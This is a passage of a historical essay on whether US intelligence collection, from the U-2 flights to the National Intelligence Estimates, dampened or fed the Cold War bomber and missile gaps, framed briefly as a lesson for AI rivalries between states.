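# Did Intelligence Collection Dampen or Feed Cold War Arms Races, and What Does It Suggest for AI Rivals?

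## The weapons, the spying and the question

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons and the aircraft and missiles to carry them. It lasted from the late 1940s to the end of the Cold War, and each government spied on the other's forces throughout. American leaders learned from this intelligence roughly how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, and twice they learned that a Soviet lead they had feared did not exist. The spying also gave both sides reasons to build, to hide and to be afraid. Historians and former officials still disagree about whether it slowed the race on balance or sped it up. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because competing states have no agreed way to inspect each other's AI programmes and may have to rely on espionage to learn about them.

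### From bombers to accurate missiles

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. For most of the next decade only an aircraft could carry such a bomb to another continent, and the Soviet air force had few capable of it. Its Tu-4 was a copy of the American B-29, and its jet-powered Tu-16, which appeared in 1954, was also a medium bomber. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of estimates in the 1950s, says either type could barely reach North America, and only on a one-way flight. The United States already had the intercontinental B-36, and the B-52 followed. When two types of Soviet heavy bomber, the Bison and the Bear, flew over Moscow in 1954 and 1955, American analysts took them as the first of a large fleet, which led to the mistaken belief in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers.

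In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Americans soon overtook it in both numbers and quality (David 2016, *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief*), and the Soviets spent the 1960s catching up. By late 1968 they had 896 ICBMs in place against 1,054 American ones. In 1972, when the two governments agreed to freeze their launchers (the pads and silos from which missiles fly), the Soviets had 1,618 and the Americans still had 1,054. Both also put missiles on submarines, which are much harder to find. The early Soviet boats were poor. In 1962 each carried three missiles with a range of 400 miles and had to surface to fire them.

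After that the race was more about accuracy than numbers. A missile that misses by a mile can still destroy a city, but it may leave a missile in a concrete silo unharmed. The AICBM Panel (1958), a US government panel on missile defence, had warned that hardening a base protects it less as the attacker's aim improves. Counterforce means aiming weapons at the rival's weapons so that few survive to strike back. According to David, the SS-9, which entered service in 1966, was the only Soviet missile of its time that could destroy American ICBMs in their silos.

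Multiple warheads made the problem worse. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If his missiles carry one warhead each, he uses two missiles to destroy one and ends up worse off, but if they carry six separately aimed warheads each, he uses one missile to destroy three. The Americans deployed such warheads first. By the end of 1973 they had several hundred missiles with three each, while most Soviet missiles still carried one and Soviet designers were testing their own multiple warheads. Both sides had large numbers of them by the early 1980s.

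### The fear of surprise attack

This arithmetic explains why the central fear was surprise attack rather than a long war. If a country keeps its bombers on a few known airfields, or its missiles in silos that the enemy can hit, an enemy that strikes first may escape most of the retaliation. The Americans also remembered Pearl Harbor, and the Soviets remembered the German invasion of June 1941. *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996), a CIA collection of declassified estimates, traces the American wish for a single central intelligence agency partly to a determination to avoid another Pearl Harbor.

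In the early Cold War, US fears of the Soviet Union went well beyond the evidence. In December 1950, during the Korean War, US intelligence agencies wrote that they could not rule out that the Soviet Union had already decided on general war. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, describes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* how analysts kept placing the possible Soviet attack a year and a half to two years ahead. A 1950 CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 usable atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons.

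President Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to study the problem. Killian's 42 scientists and engineers held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence bodies and delivered "Meeting the Threat of a Surprise Attack" in February 1955. MIT's AeroAstro department notes that the study had three parts: offensive forces, continental defence and intelligence. So the panel treated spying and weapons as answers to the same danger. It also urged top national priority for ballistic missiles, as Killian later reminded the president in a set of notes. A scientist named McMillan then briefed Eisenhower on two unsettled questions in *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*. He asked whether the enemy might have a force large enough to destroy the American bases completely and, if so, what the United States could still strike back with.

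Soviet fears are harder to document. Garthoff finds that Soviet estimates, like American ones, always assumed the other side would start the war, and that they seem to have considerably exaggerated Western belligerence. In 1981 that assumption led to Operation RYAN, in which Soviet intelligence officers searched for signs of a coming nuclear attack.

### A closed country and an open one

The United States needed spies more than the Soviet Union did. In the mid-1960s, a reader of The New Republic, an American weekly magazine, could learn that the United States had 416 Polaris submarine missiles, 800 Minuteman and 54 Titan ICBMs and 933 intercontinental bombers. Congress debated the budgets that paid for them. The Soviet Union published nothing comparable. Police surveillance defeated most attempts to recruit agents near Soviet military sites, and the CIA's history describes the bases, deployed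 weapons and arms factories as almost invisible. Foreigners saw only what the Soviet authorities arranged to show them, chiefly at the annual parades.

The American government therefore needed espionage to answer basic questions, which a CIA introduction to technical intelligence lists as how many weapons the Soviet Union had, what they could do and where they were. Soviet leaders could learn much of this about the United States from published sources. Spies were more useful to them for finding out what American leaders intended and for stealing designs. Because of secrecy, Soviet leaders could also exaggerate the size of their forces, and one good photograph would expose the exaggeration. The United States lost far less when the Soviets photographed an American base.

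In principle, the two countries could have agreed to inspections instead. A 1958 interagency report on surprise attack, now at the National Security Archive, included appendices by the State Department and the CIA on what an inspection agreement with the Soviet Union would mean. But during the period that mattered most, the United States collected intelligence without Soviet consent.

### How they looked

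From July 1956 to May 1960, the CIA photographed parts of the Soviet Union from the U-2, an aircraft built to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters. Satellites took over from August 1960. Corona, the first successful type, returned its film to Earth in capsules. It searched very large areas, and in 1963 it could make out objects about ten feet across. A second type, Gambit, covered less ground but could make out objects two feet across, enough detail to study a weapon that Corona had found.

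Photographs showed missiles that stood in the open but revealed little about their range or accuracy, so the Americans also intercepted signals. A missile under test radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers. American ground stations, ships and aircraft intercepted this telemetry, and radars in Turkey tracked launches from a nearby Soviet test range. Tunnels in Vienna and Berlin gave access to Soviet military telephone lines. Analysts also examined debris from space and photographs that officials had taken with hand-held cameras at the Moscow parades.

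Human agents mattered less than spy fiction suggests. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, attributes the breakthroughs to the U-2 and Corona because the CIA had few well-placed sources inside the Soviet Union. Garthoff and David, neither of whom had a satellite programme to defend, agree that agents contributed far less than machines, though a few individuals were exceptions. An agent can in principle report a decision before construction starts, which a camera cannot do.

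### How an estimate was written

The agencies pooled this intelligence for the president in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which contained their agreed written judgement on a question, with dissents in footnotes. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the office that produced the estimates for most of the 1950s and 1960s, described the procedure in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*, which he began in 1965 and finished in 1976.

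An estimate began with a request, often from the president's National Security Council staff. Kent's office wrote terms of reference, a list of questions the paper had to address whether or not anyone could answer them. The State Department, the armed services and other agencies sent written contributions, which a small board of senior officials used to prepare a draft. The agencies' representatives argued over the draft paragraph by paragraph before it went to a committee of intelligence chiefs for approval. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks. Major estimates on Soviet forces often took six to eight months, and Kent records that they had to be ready in November or December, in time for the American budget.

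The armed services took part in the estimates because they knew most about foreign armies, fleets and air forces, and in the 1950s they supplied much of the military material. But the estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and presided over the other agencies, and Kent insists that the service chiefs could not outvote him even when they were a clear majority. They could record their dissent in a footnote, which Kent thought indispensable because without it the agencies would either have compromised on platitudes or revolted. A chief who could dissent this way also had less reason to lobby the White House behind the Director's back.

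Some footnotes matched the budget requests of the service that wrote them. When the Air Force wanted funds for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any remark that the Soviets had little interest in building one. In the late 1950s it insisted that the Soviet heavy bomber force would grow considerably while it was asking for a large fleet of B-52s. Kent admits that it may be unfair to infer a motive from this, and he was not neutral, since he had spent his career on the other side of those arguments. He also allows that officers who had grown up equating their service with the nation's safety could sincerely believe what suited it.

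Two weaknesses in the estimates had little to do with budgets. First, words of probability meant different things to different people. When the board wrote in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility", one member meant odds of 80 to 20 in favour and another meant 20 to 80. Second, an NIE mixed estimates of what the rival had now with projections of what it would have in some later year. In an estimate of March 1956, the agencies conceded that their figures for 1959 rested partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. McMillan warned Eisenhower that charts tend to make such figures "look like fact".

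### What would count as dampening or feeding

The best-known theory of the race came from Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967. He argued that, whatever either side intended, its building triggered building by the other, which he called the "action-reaction phenomenon" (passage reprinted by the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2014). If he was right, accurate intelligence should matter a great deal, because each side would be reacting to its picture of the other. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) compared the forecasts of successive Secretaries with what the Soviets went on to deploy. In 49 of 51 cases the real number was above the middle of the forecast range, which is evidence against the view that exaggerated threats drove the whole race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American policy institute, calls the action-reaction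 account "generally bogus". Records published by the National Security Archive (2021) show that status was also a motive. Neither superpower wanted to be "inferior" and both sought an advantage, which gave them a reason to build regardless of what their spies reported.

Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, makes the boldest claim for the benefits of spying in her foreword to Steury's collection. She holds that confidence in detecting any major Soviet programme made the competition "more restrained and cheaper than it might have been". This is the CIA's assessment of its own work, and it compares the actual arms race with a hypothetical one. The claim can be tested by separating the effects that collection can have on estimates, on weapons orders, on a rival who learns what the spies saw, and on a rival who notices the spying. Collection dampened the race if the two sides ended up with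 fewer weapons, or less fear of attack, than they would have had without it, and fed the race if they ended up with more.

| Where collection acts | Evidence of dampening | Evidence of feeding |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate | Leaders drop an exaggerated figure for one nearer the truth | A misleading sighting, or a blank that analysts fill with the worst case, pushes the figure above the truth |
| The weapons order | The government cancels, cuts or delays a planned weapon, and officials give the new figure as a reason | The government orders more, or buys weapons to hit the sites that the spies located |
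| The rival who learns what the spies saw | The rival stops bluffing, or accepts limits that both sides can check | The rival sees that its weakness is known and builds faster |
| The rival who notices the spying | The rival puts up with it because it calms the other side | The rival spends on concealment and air defence, or takes the spying for preparation to attack |

A lower estimate doesn't by itself show that intelligence dampened or fed an arms race. The estimate may be wrong. American analysts expected Soviet medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but Garthoff reports that there were more than twice as many by 1960. It may come too late, after Congress has voted the money. It may only repair damage done by earlier collection, as with the bomber scare, which foreign observers' reports of the Moscow air shows had caused. Or it may be correct and show that the rival is weak,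 which will reassure one president and tempt another to exploit the weakness. Showing that an estimate affected weapons requires the plans from before and after it arrived, and some sign that the estimate, rather than a budget ceiling or a failed test, made the difference.

Such evidence is scarce on the Soviet side. Garthoff noted that historians still lacked adequate information on how Soviet intelligence judged the West. The American files have a similar gap. Garthoff found that US estimators almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American ones, including American programmes that their own estimates had helped to justify.

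## The bomber gap and the first U-2 flights

### From ten aircraft to seven hundred

Foreign observers first saw the Bison, a four-engine jet bomber in the class of the American B-52, at the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow. American analysts had expected such an aircraft, though not so soon. They had assumed that Soviet designers would first build something like the B-36 as a step up from the Tu-4, and that factories would produce jet heavy bombers in large numbers only towards the end of the decade. A 1954 NIE projected about 100 of them by mid-1959.

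The air displays of 1955 upset this timetable. According to the CIA's history of the estimates, ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand, circled and came back in a different formation, so onlookers counted at least 20. Analysts routinely allowed for aircraft that were unfit to fly, so they took 20 in the air to mean up to 40 in the inventory. In July the Soviets also showed three turboprop Bears, which also seemed to be in series production. The analysts concluded that a crash programme was under way, and their estimates of factory output rose fast.

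The agencies set out a full projection in March 1956, in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). They estimated that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 January of that year, but conceded that the evidence for Bears in units was tenuous. They projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears for mid-1959.

The jump from 75 to 700 was based mostly on assumptions rather than counted aircraft. The agencies admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They saw no sign that the Soviets meant to disband any long-range units, so they assumed that the units would stay, come closer to full strength, and replace their 760 ageing Tu-4s with new types. They also relied on their own view of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They therefore expected the factories to produce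 about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by mid-1959, which meant building about 16 Bisons a month from January 1956. According to figures the agencies later accepted, the Soviets built about two Bisons a month between mid-1956 and mid-1957.

In public, the Air Force gave a higher figure, claiming that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons. Early in 1956 its chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, told a Senate committee that the Soviets had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s, and would keep the advantage if production followed the curve "we are now predicting". Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, then held three months of hearings, which concluded that the Soviet Union would gain air superiority between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay testified that the Soviets would be stronger from 1958 and might therefore feel that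 they should attack.

### How well attested is the fly-past story?

The story of the circling bombers is the most famous part of this episode, but the evidence for it is thin. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1998), in *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974*, state as fact that ten Bisons making several passes accounted for more than 30 reported sightings in the spring and summer of 1955. Michael Krepon, a writer on arms control, says in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) that ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times and were counted as 60. In the CIA's history of the estimates, ten planes were counted as only 20, and the historians hedge with "appear" and "apparently". They rely on a book by the scholar Lawrence Freedman and place the display on Aviation Day on one page and on May Day on the next. None of these accounts cites a Soviet order or a Soviet pilot.

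There is better evidence that the fleet was small. According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. The agencies estimated that Soviet factories had built about 40 of each by that July. These numbers fit well with a production run that had reached only ten Bisons in mid-1955.

The same document contains the closest thing to a contemporary test of the story. In May 1957 the agencies reviewed their evidence on heavy bombers to see whether the Soviets had fooled them into an overestimate. They thought it unlikely, mainly because the Soviets had not used easy ways to push the estimate higher. The latest evidence had lowered the estimate, and the Soviets could easily have withheld or altered much of that evidence. The judgement concerned the count for July 1956, so it does not rule out deception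 at the 1955 display, where the repeated passes remain plausible but unproven.

The trick also matters less than its fame suggests. Even if it happened exactly as the CIA's historians describe, it added about 30 aircraft to the American count. Assumptions made in Washington accounted for the other 600 or so in the projection.

### What the U-2 photographed

President Eisenhower had approved every stage of the U-2's development, but he hesitated to send it over Soviet territory because he feared that the flights might lead to hostilities. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that he agreed mainly because of the need to confirm or disprove the claims about Soviet bombers and missiles. On 21 June 1956 he gave the CIA permission for ten days of flights. Twining, who was about to lead an Air Force delegation to the Moscow air show, then delayed them by asking that no U-2 cross the Soviet border until his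 party had left. After that the CIA had to wait for the clouds to clear.

The first aircraft left Wiesbaden in West Germany on 4 July and flew over Poland and Belorussia to Leningrad. Its main target was the city's naval shipyards, where the Soviets built submarines, but the planners also routed it over several large military airfields to count Bisons. On 5 July a second flight went more than 200 kilometres beyond Moscow. Cloud hid most of the capital, but the camera photographed the Fili factory, where workers assembled the Bison, and the airfield at Ramenskoye, where crews tested it. Two more flights on 9 July covered parts of Belorussia and Ukraine, although a broken shutter ruined much of the film from one of them. A fifth, on 10 July, covered the Crimea. That evening, after a Soviet protest, Eisenhower stopped the programme.

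Interpreters in Washington studied the film until the end of August and found no Bison bombers at any of the nine long-range bomber bases the flights had covered. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography, and the White House used them to refuse the Air Force extra B-52s. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the pictures settled the argument over Soviet bomber strength.

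The photographs did not prove that much. In March the agencies had believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 25 home airfields, and the U-2 had covered only nine. None of the nine had a Bison, which made a fleet of almost 100 very hard to believe. But photographs taken in July 1956 could not show how many bombers the Soviets would build by 1960, and the alarming figures were for later years.

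### Did the estimate first rise?

The successive National Intelligence Estimates give little support to a popular account in which U-2 photographs raised the American estimate of Soviet bombers before it came down. In that account, a U-2 photographed Bisons on a single airfield, and analysts multiplied the count by the number of Soviet bomber bases.

The first NIE after the flights, which the agencies approved on 2 August 1956, projected about 800 heavy bombers in Soviet units by mid-1960. Its predecessor, from March, had projected 700 by mid-1959, with the force growing by nearly 180 aircraft a year. An increase of 100 over the additional year is, if anything, a slower build-up.

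The dates also make the story less likely. The agencies began work on the August paper on 7 May, two months before any U-2 crossed the Soviet border. The CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956) lists the current number of heavy bombers and the future size of the long-range force among the points that took longest to agree. The interpreters still had four weeks of work left when the chiefs signed the paper. Somebody in the Air Force could still have multiplied the bombers at one airfield by 25 that July, but the agreed estimate shows no sign of it. The count of bombers already built went down, as the agencies noted the following May.

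The projection took longer to change. In May 1957 the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which drafted the NIEs, reviewed the August paper in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). The August paper had forecast about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in units by mid-1957. The Board now believed that there were 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, based on observed deliveries of aircraft. It wrote that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates" and that the forecast of 800 was in question. But it advised against issuing a correction because the evidence did not yet show what kind of force the Soviets intended, the subject was contentious, and the Board did not want to revise the bomber estimate separately from the submarine and missile estimates in the same annual paper. The figure of 800 therefore stood until November 1957, sixteen months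 after the flights.

The new estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), rested on what the agencies called "unusually good evidence" about the one factory known to build the Bison, which had completed 65 by mid-1957. Poorer evidence on the Bear indicated about 50. The agencies still allowed for as many as 90 Bisons in units, which would have required a second factory, and they conceded that they had almost no evidence of one. They cut the projection for mid-1960 to between 400 and 600 aircraft, now counting tankers as well as bombers.

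The services disputed that range. The Air Force held that all the aircraft in it would be bombers and that the Soviets would have another 300 to 350 tankers. The Army and the Joint Staff replied that even the low end required an increase in production that no one had observed. The Navy preferred the lower figures, at least until mid-1958. The 1958 NIE lowered the range for 1960 to between 100 and 200. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, who was a White House aide, compared the two estimates year by year. It reported that the agencies now believed the Soviets had probably decided, within the previous year or so, not to rapidly build up their existing heavy bombers.

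| NIE | What the agencies projected | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons |
| March 1956 | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons, about 100 Bears |
| August 1956 | About 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957 | 65 Bisons, about 50 Bears |
| August 1956 | About 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960 | About 200 at most |
| November 1957 | 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960 | About 200 at most |
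| 1958 | 100–200 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960 | About 200 at most |

The mid-1957 numbers in the last column are the agencies' own November 1957 count of aircraft built. The others come from the CIA's history, which gives the total number of Bisons the Soviets ever built and the number of Bears they kept in long-range service through the Cold War. The 1954 projection was the closest of the early ones, but the agencies abandoned it after the air displays.

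The U-2 flights therefore corrected the estimate of how many bombers the Soviets had in 1956, while analysts lowered their projection of the future force over the next two years as Soviet factories did not produce the expected aircraft. In their 1957 estimate, analysts suggested that Soviet planners had chosen a modest programme because a large one was expensive, general war seemed unlikely for some years, and missiles would soon do the bombers' job. Khrushchev had been telling the Soviet press that bombers were losing their importance, and the analysts wondered whether he was preparing the public for a smaller force or covering up production delays.

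Meanwhile, the medium bomber force was growing faster than estimated. In March 1956 the agencies had projected 700 Badgers, the NATO name for the Tu-16, by mid-1959, but by mid-1957 they already counted about 850.

### A secret kept from Congress

The officials who knew why the Bison count had dropped were not allowed to explain it. After the Soviet protest, Eisenhower ordered that nobody mention the U-2 outside the executive branch, or inside it to anyone who did not directly need to know. In November 1956 the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production without naming their source. After months of testimony about Soviet superiority, some members of Congress concluded either that the Air Force had inflated the old numbers to get a bigger budget or that the White House had ordered smaller ones to save money. Both conclusions were reasonable for people who did not know about the U-2.

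The Soviet government already knew about the flights, which secrecy of this kind would usually hide from the country under observation. Its note of 10 July traced parts of two routes but misidentified the aircraft as an Air Force bomber. Eisenhower worried at least as much about opinion at home. He told Dulles on 19 July that Soviet protests were one thing, but that a loss of confidence by the American people, once they learned that their country had broken international law, "would be quite another".

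The restrictions also hampered the people who wrote the estimates. The CIA's Office of Security gave clearances to particular posts rather than to individuals, kept the photographs in a locked room and barred the information from the agency's publications. Pedlow and Welzenbach conclude that many analysts never saw material that would have greatly helped them. This may partly explain why the figure of 800 lasted as long as it did, although the Board gave other reasons in May 1957.

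Eisenhower himself went on playing down the Soviet bomber threat in public, and took heavy criticism for it, without producing the photographs.

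## How the missile gap was projected without sight of a missile base

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an ICBM. American officials had good reason to believe it. A U-2 had photographed the edge of the new test range, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, three weeks earlier, and another flew directly over it two days after the announcement. On 4 October a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and a second satellite followed within weeks. For the next three years American analysts watched missiles leave Tyuratam, but they could not find any other place from which the Soviets could launch one.

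### Boasts about mass production

Soviet leaders began threatening to use missiles before they had ones with the necessary range. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, Premier Bulganin asked the British government how it would like to be attacked by a country whose missiles could reach Britain. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recalls in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the Soviet missile then in service could not reach England and that the Soviets had not yet tested the one that could. Years later, a British air force officer told him that the threat had sent two squadrons home from the Mediterranean, though this account rests on the analyst's memory of what the officer remembered.

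On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". But CIA analysts later established that the Soviets had four ICBM launchers in mid-1960 and still only four in mid-1961.

*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter from the early 1970s, traces how the claim entered American analysis. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, asked the analysts who monitored Soviet broadcasts to examine Moscow's statements about rockets. In June 1959 he and a colleague, Edward Proctor, wrote a paper on the results, in which they accepted mass production as fact. Inlow's branch had reported the previous winter that there was little new evidence on Soviet ICBMs.

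The bluff was easy because Khrushchev did not have to build dummy missiles or stage a parade. The tests and satellites were real, and only a thorough search of the country could show that no large force stood behind them. American analysts also understood why he might exaggerate. Early in 1960 the agencies wrote that Soviet leaders regarded ICBMs as psychological and political weapons of the first importance. This gave Khrushchev a reason to pretend he had missiles as well as to build them, but the agencies mainly took it as evidence that he would build them.

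### Too few tests

In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. The difference became known as the missile gap.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a 1983 chapter that Bird reprints, argues that there was no solid evidence for the figure of 500. He says Air Force intelligence took a failed bomber projection, changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. The estimates fit this account only loosely, because in November 1957 the agencies still projected several hundred heavy bombers in addition to the missiles. Kaplan more convincingly traces such numbers to American targeting studies, which had worked out how many weapons an attacker would need to hit the main targets in the United States. Analysts then assumed that the Soviets aimed to build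 that many.

The first doubts arose because the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests by the summer of 1958. That August Thomas Lanphier, a former aide to Senator Symington, told Allen Dulles that the CIA's staff was misleading him and that the Soviets had fired many more. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM and stood to gain from a large Soviet programme. A committee led by an Air Force colonel investigated and found nothing to support him. Its best guess was that his informants had included tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same American radar in Turkey could detect.

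Lanphier was not satisfied. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so he reasoned that the Soviets must have fired more than six by then if they were going to have 100 ICBMs in 1959 or 1960. This was sound, but it was equally sound to reason that if they had fired only six, they were not about to have 100. Dulles and his staff slowly came to this second conclusion over the following months.

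In August 1959 Dulles convened a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had known of ten Soviet missile tests and had expected 20 to 30 more by July, but there had been 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", a sharp change from the earlier belief in a crash effort. It still thought the Soviets might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

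From the tests, the panel also correctly estimated that the missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and could carry a 6,000-pound warhead. Its members were less successful at identifying a base. They picked Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia, where the construction resembled that at Tyuratam, but the Soviets abandoned the work there that same year.

### One factory or two

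The most important estimate of the controversy was NIE 11-8-59, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (CIA, 1960), which the agencies approved on 9 February 1960. They had no direct evidence of how the Soviets meant to deploy the SS-6 missile, but thought it might travel by rail and fire from little more than a concrete slab beside a special track. They also had nothing like their evidence on the Bison bomber, whose factory they had known. American attachés had photographed tail numbers outside the factory, and according to Kaplan these showed the CIA that the Soviets built the aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

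The agencies therefore began by asking how many missiles the Soviets would need. The main targets were missile sites, command posts and the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American long-range bomber force. The answer depended on the accuracy and reliability of the SS-6 missile. In the best case, the agencies thought, half the missiles fired in early 1960 would land within three nautical miles of their targets, and 75 per cent would complete the flight. In the worst case, the figures were five nautical miles and 55 per cent. Allowing for some improvement by mid-1961, the Soviets would need 225 missiles on launchers in the best case and 470 in the worst. To destroy the hardened sites as well, they would need 480 in the best case and 1,340 in the worst.

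The range of 225 to 1,340 was too wide to be useful, so the agencies based their numbers on factory output. They assumed that one large assembly plant was already operating and would reach a peak of 15 missiles a month, and that construction crews would eventually finish nine launchers a month. This gave 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 by mid-1961. With a second plant, whose missiles would reach the troops six to nine months after those from the first, the mid-1961 figure rose to 200.

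The agencies introduced these figures as an example of what "calculations could allow for". Five paragraphs later they called the same figures "the probable Soviet ICBM program". They recognised that delays from breakdowns and bottlenecks were usual but made no allowance for them. The two-plant version also required the Soviets to have up to 100 launch sites under construction at once in the second half of 1960, though nobody had yet seen a launch site.

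Parkinson and Potter set the projections beside the number of launchers that later analysis of the Soviet programme established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The projection for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. For mid-1963, the agencies' projection was wrong by a factor of four or five and the Air Force's by a factor of seven.

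The agencies' main error was to infer from continued tests of the SS-6 that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was a poor weapon because its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for smaller missiles, but American analysts did not know this. The SS-6 was also the main rocket of the Soviet space programme, which gave the Soviets another reason to keep firing it. The Hyland panel had considered whether some of the tests were really for space flight, but the continued testing remained the strongest evidence anyone had.

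### What the Soviets could build and what they wanted

On 29 January 1960, before the estimate was final, Dulles had to defend the new figures at a joint hearing of two Senate committees under Senator Lyndon Johnson. A year earlier Neil McElroy, then Secretary of Defense, had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, had just told the House of Representatives that there was no gap. Gates explained that the agencies had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they intended to build. Johnson wanted to know why the agencies had made this change.

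Dulles repeatedly replied that the yardstick had changed, but that the CIA had also learned more about the Soviet programme. He showed the senators that 15 of the 21 successful long-range firings had taken place in 1959, and told them that about 20 per cent of the tests had failed after launch. The CIA did not know how many missiles had failed on the pad. He put the number of missiles ready for use at "a few, say ten", which was a planning assumption. The committees' lawyer, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined him until after half past five. The senators found it hard to see how Dulles could be so sure. They did not know about the U-2, and Kaplan writes that Symington and most other Democrats had heard only the Air Force's figures.

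Johnson had a point, since the new measure made the estimate harder to check. Engineers can argue about how many missiles a factory could build in a year, but an estimate of how many the Soviet leaders wanted depends on a theory of those leaders, and the agencies did not share one. Most of them thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, and to strike first if they believed one was coming. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", with which they could force their will on the United States or destroy it.

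Walsh's estimate of 185 missiles for mid-1961 fell within the agencies' own range, and he did not claim to have found more missiles. All the agencies accepted that the Soviets had the industry to build the force he described. His numbers rose above theirs from 1962 onwards because of the disagreement over Soviet goals. The Army and Navy accepted the same range for mid-1961 but expected the Soviets to be near the bottom of it.

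### Ninety-five suspected places

Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a full review. Inlow had to report within a week, and he stressed that nobody had identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. The CIA had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on deployment, and Inlow said that doubling or tripling that number would probably not speed up the work much in the next year or two.

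The Air Force had briefed the intelligence chiefs from its own list of suspected sites but had not shared the list. Colonel Earl McFarland, who chaired the agencies' joint missile committee, had to demand a written copy from the Air Force, his own service. A working group with members from the armed services, the CIA and the NSA then reviewed the evidence.

The group finished its report in April 1960. Judging from a later study, it had examined about 95 places and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated none as probable and four as possible, left 12 undetermined, and judged the other 78 or so doubtful or negative. A second, permanent group, chaired by an Air Force major, also found no operational site beyond the test range. According to the NSA analyst, who joined this group, it met almost daily in late summer and reviewed about six places a day.

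The Air Force argued that the bases could lie in the large parts of the Soviet Union that U-2s had not covered. Officers in SAC's intelligence branch claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

Proctor and Inlow accepted that gaps in the photographs could explain why nobody had seen a base, but argued that they could not explain why there was so little other sign of a large programme. They had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and used the answers to estimate what the Soviets would need to deploy 500. Inlow concluded that it would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, and numerous factories. A programme that large should have left signs that could be detected without U-2 photographs. The argument depended on the assumption that the Soviets built missile bases much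 as the Americans did, and it was much stronger against a force of 500 missiles than against one of 50.

In February, the agencies had rejected the idea that the Soviets would have 480 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, partly because there was no indication of the crash programme this would require. They did not apply the same test to their own figure of 140 launchers, although there was no indication of those either.

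### Three programmes in place of one

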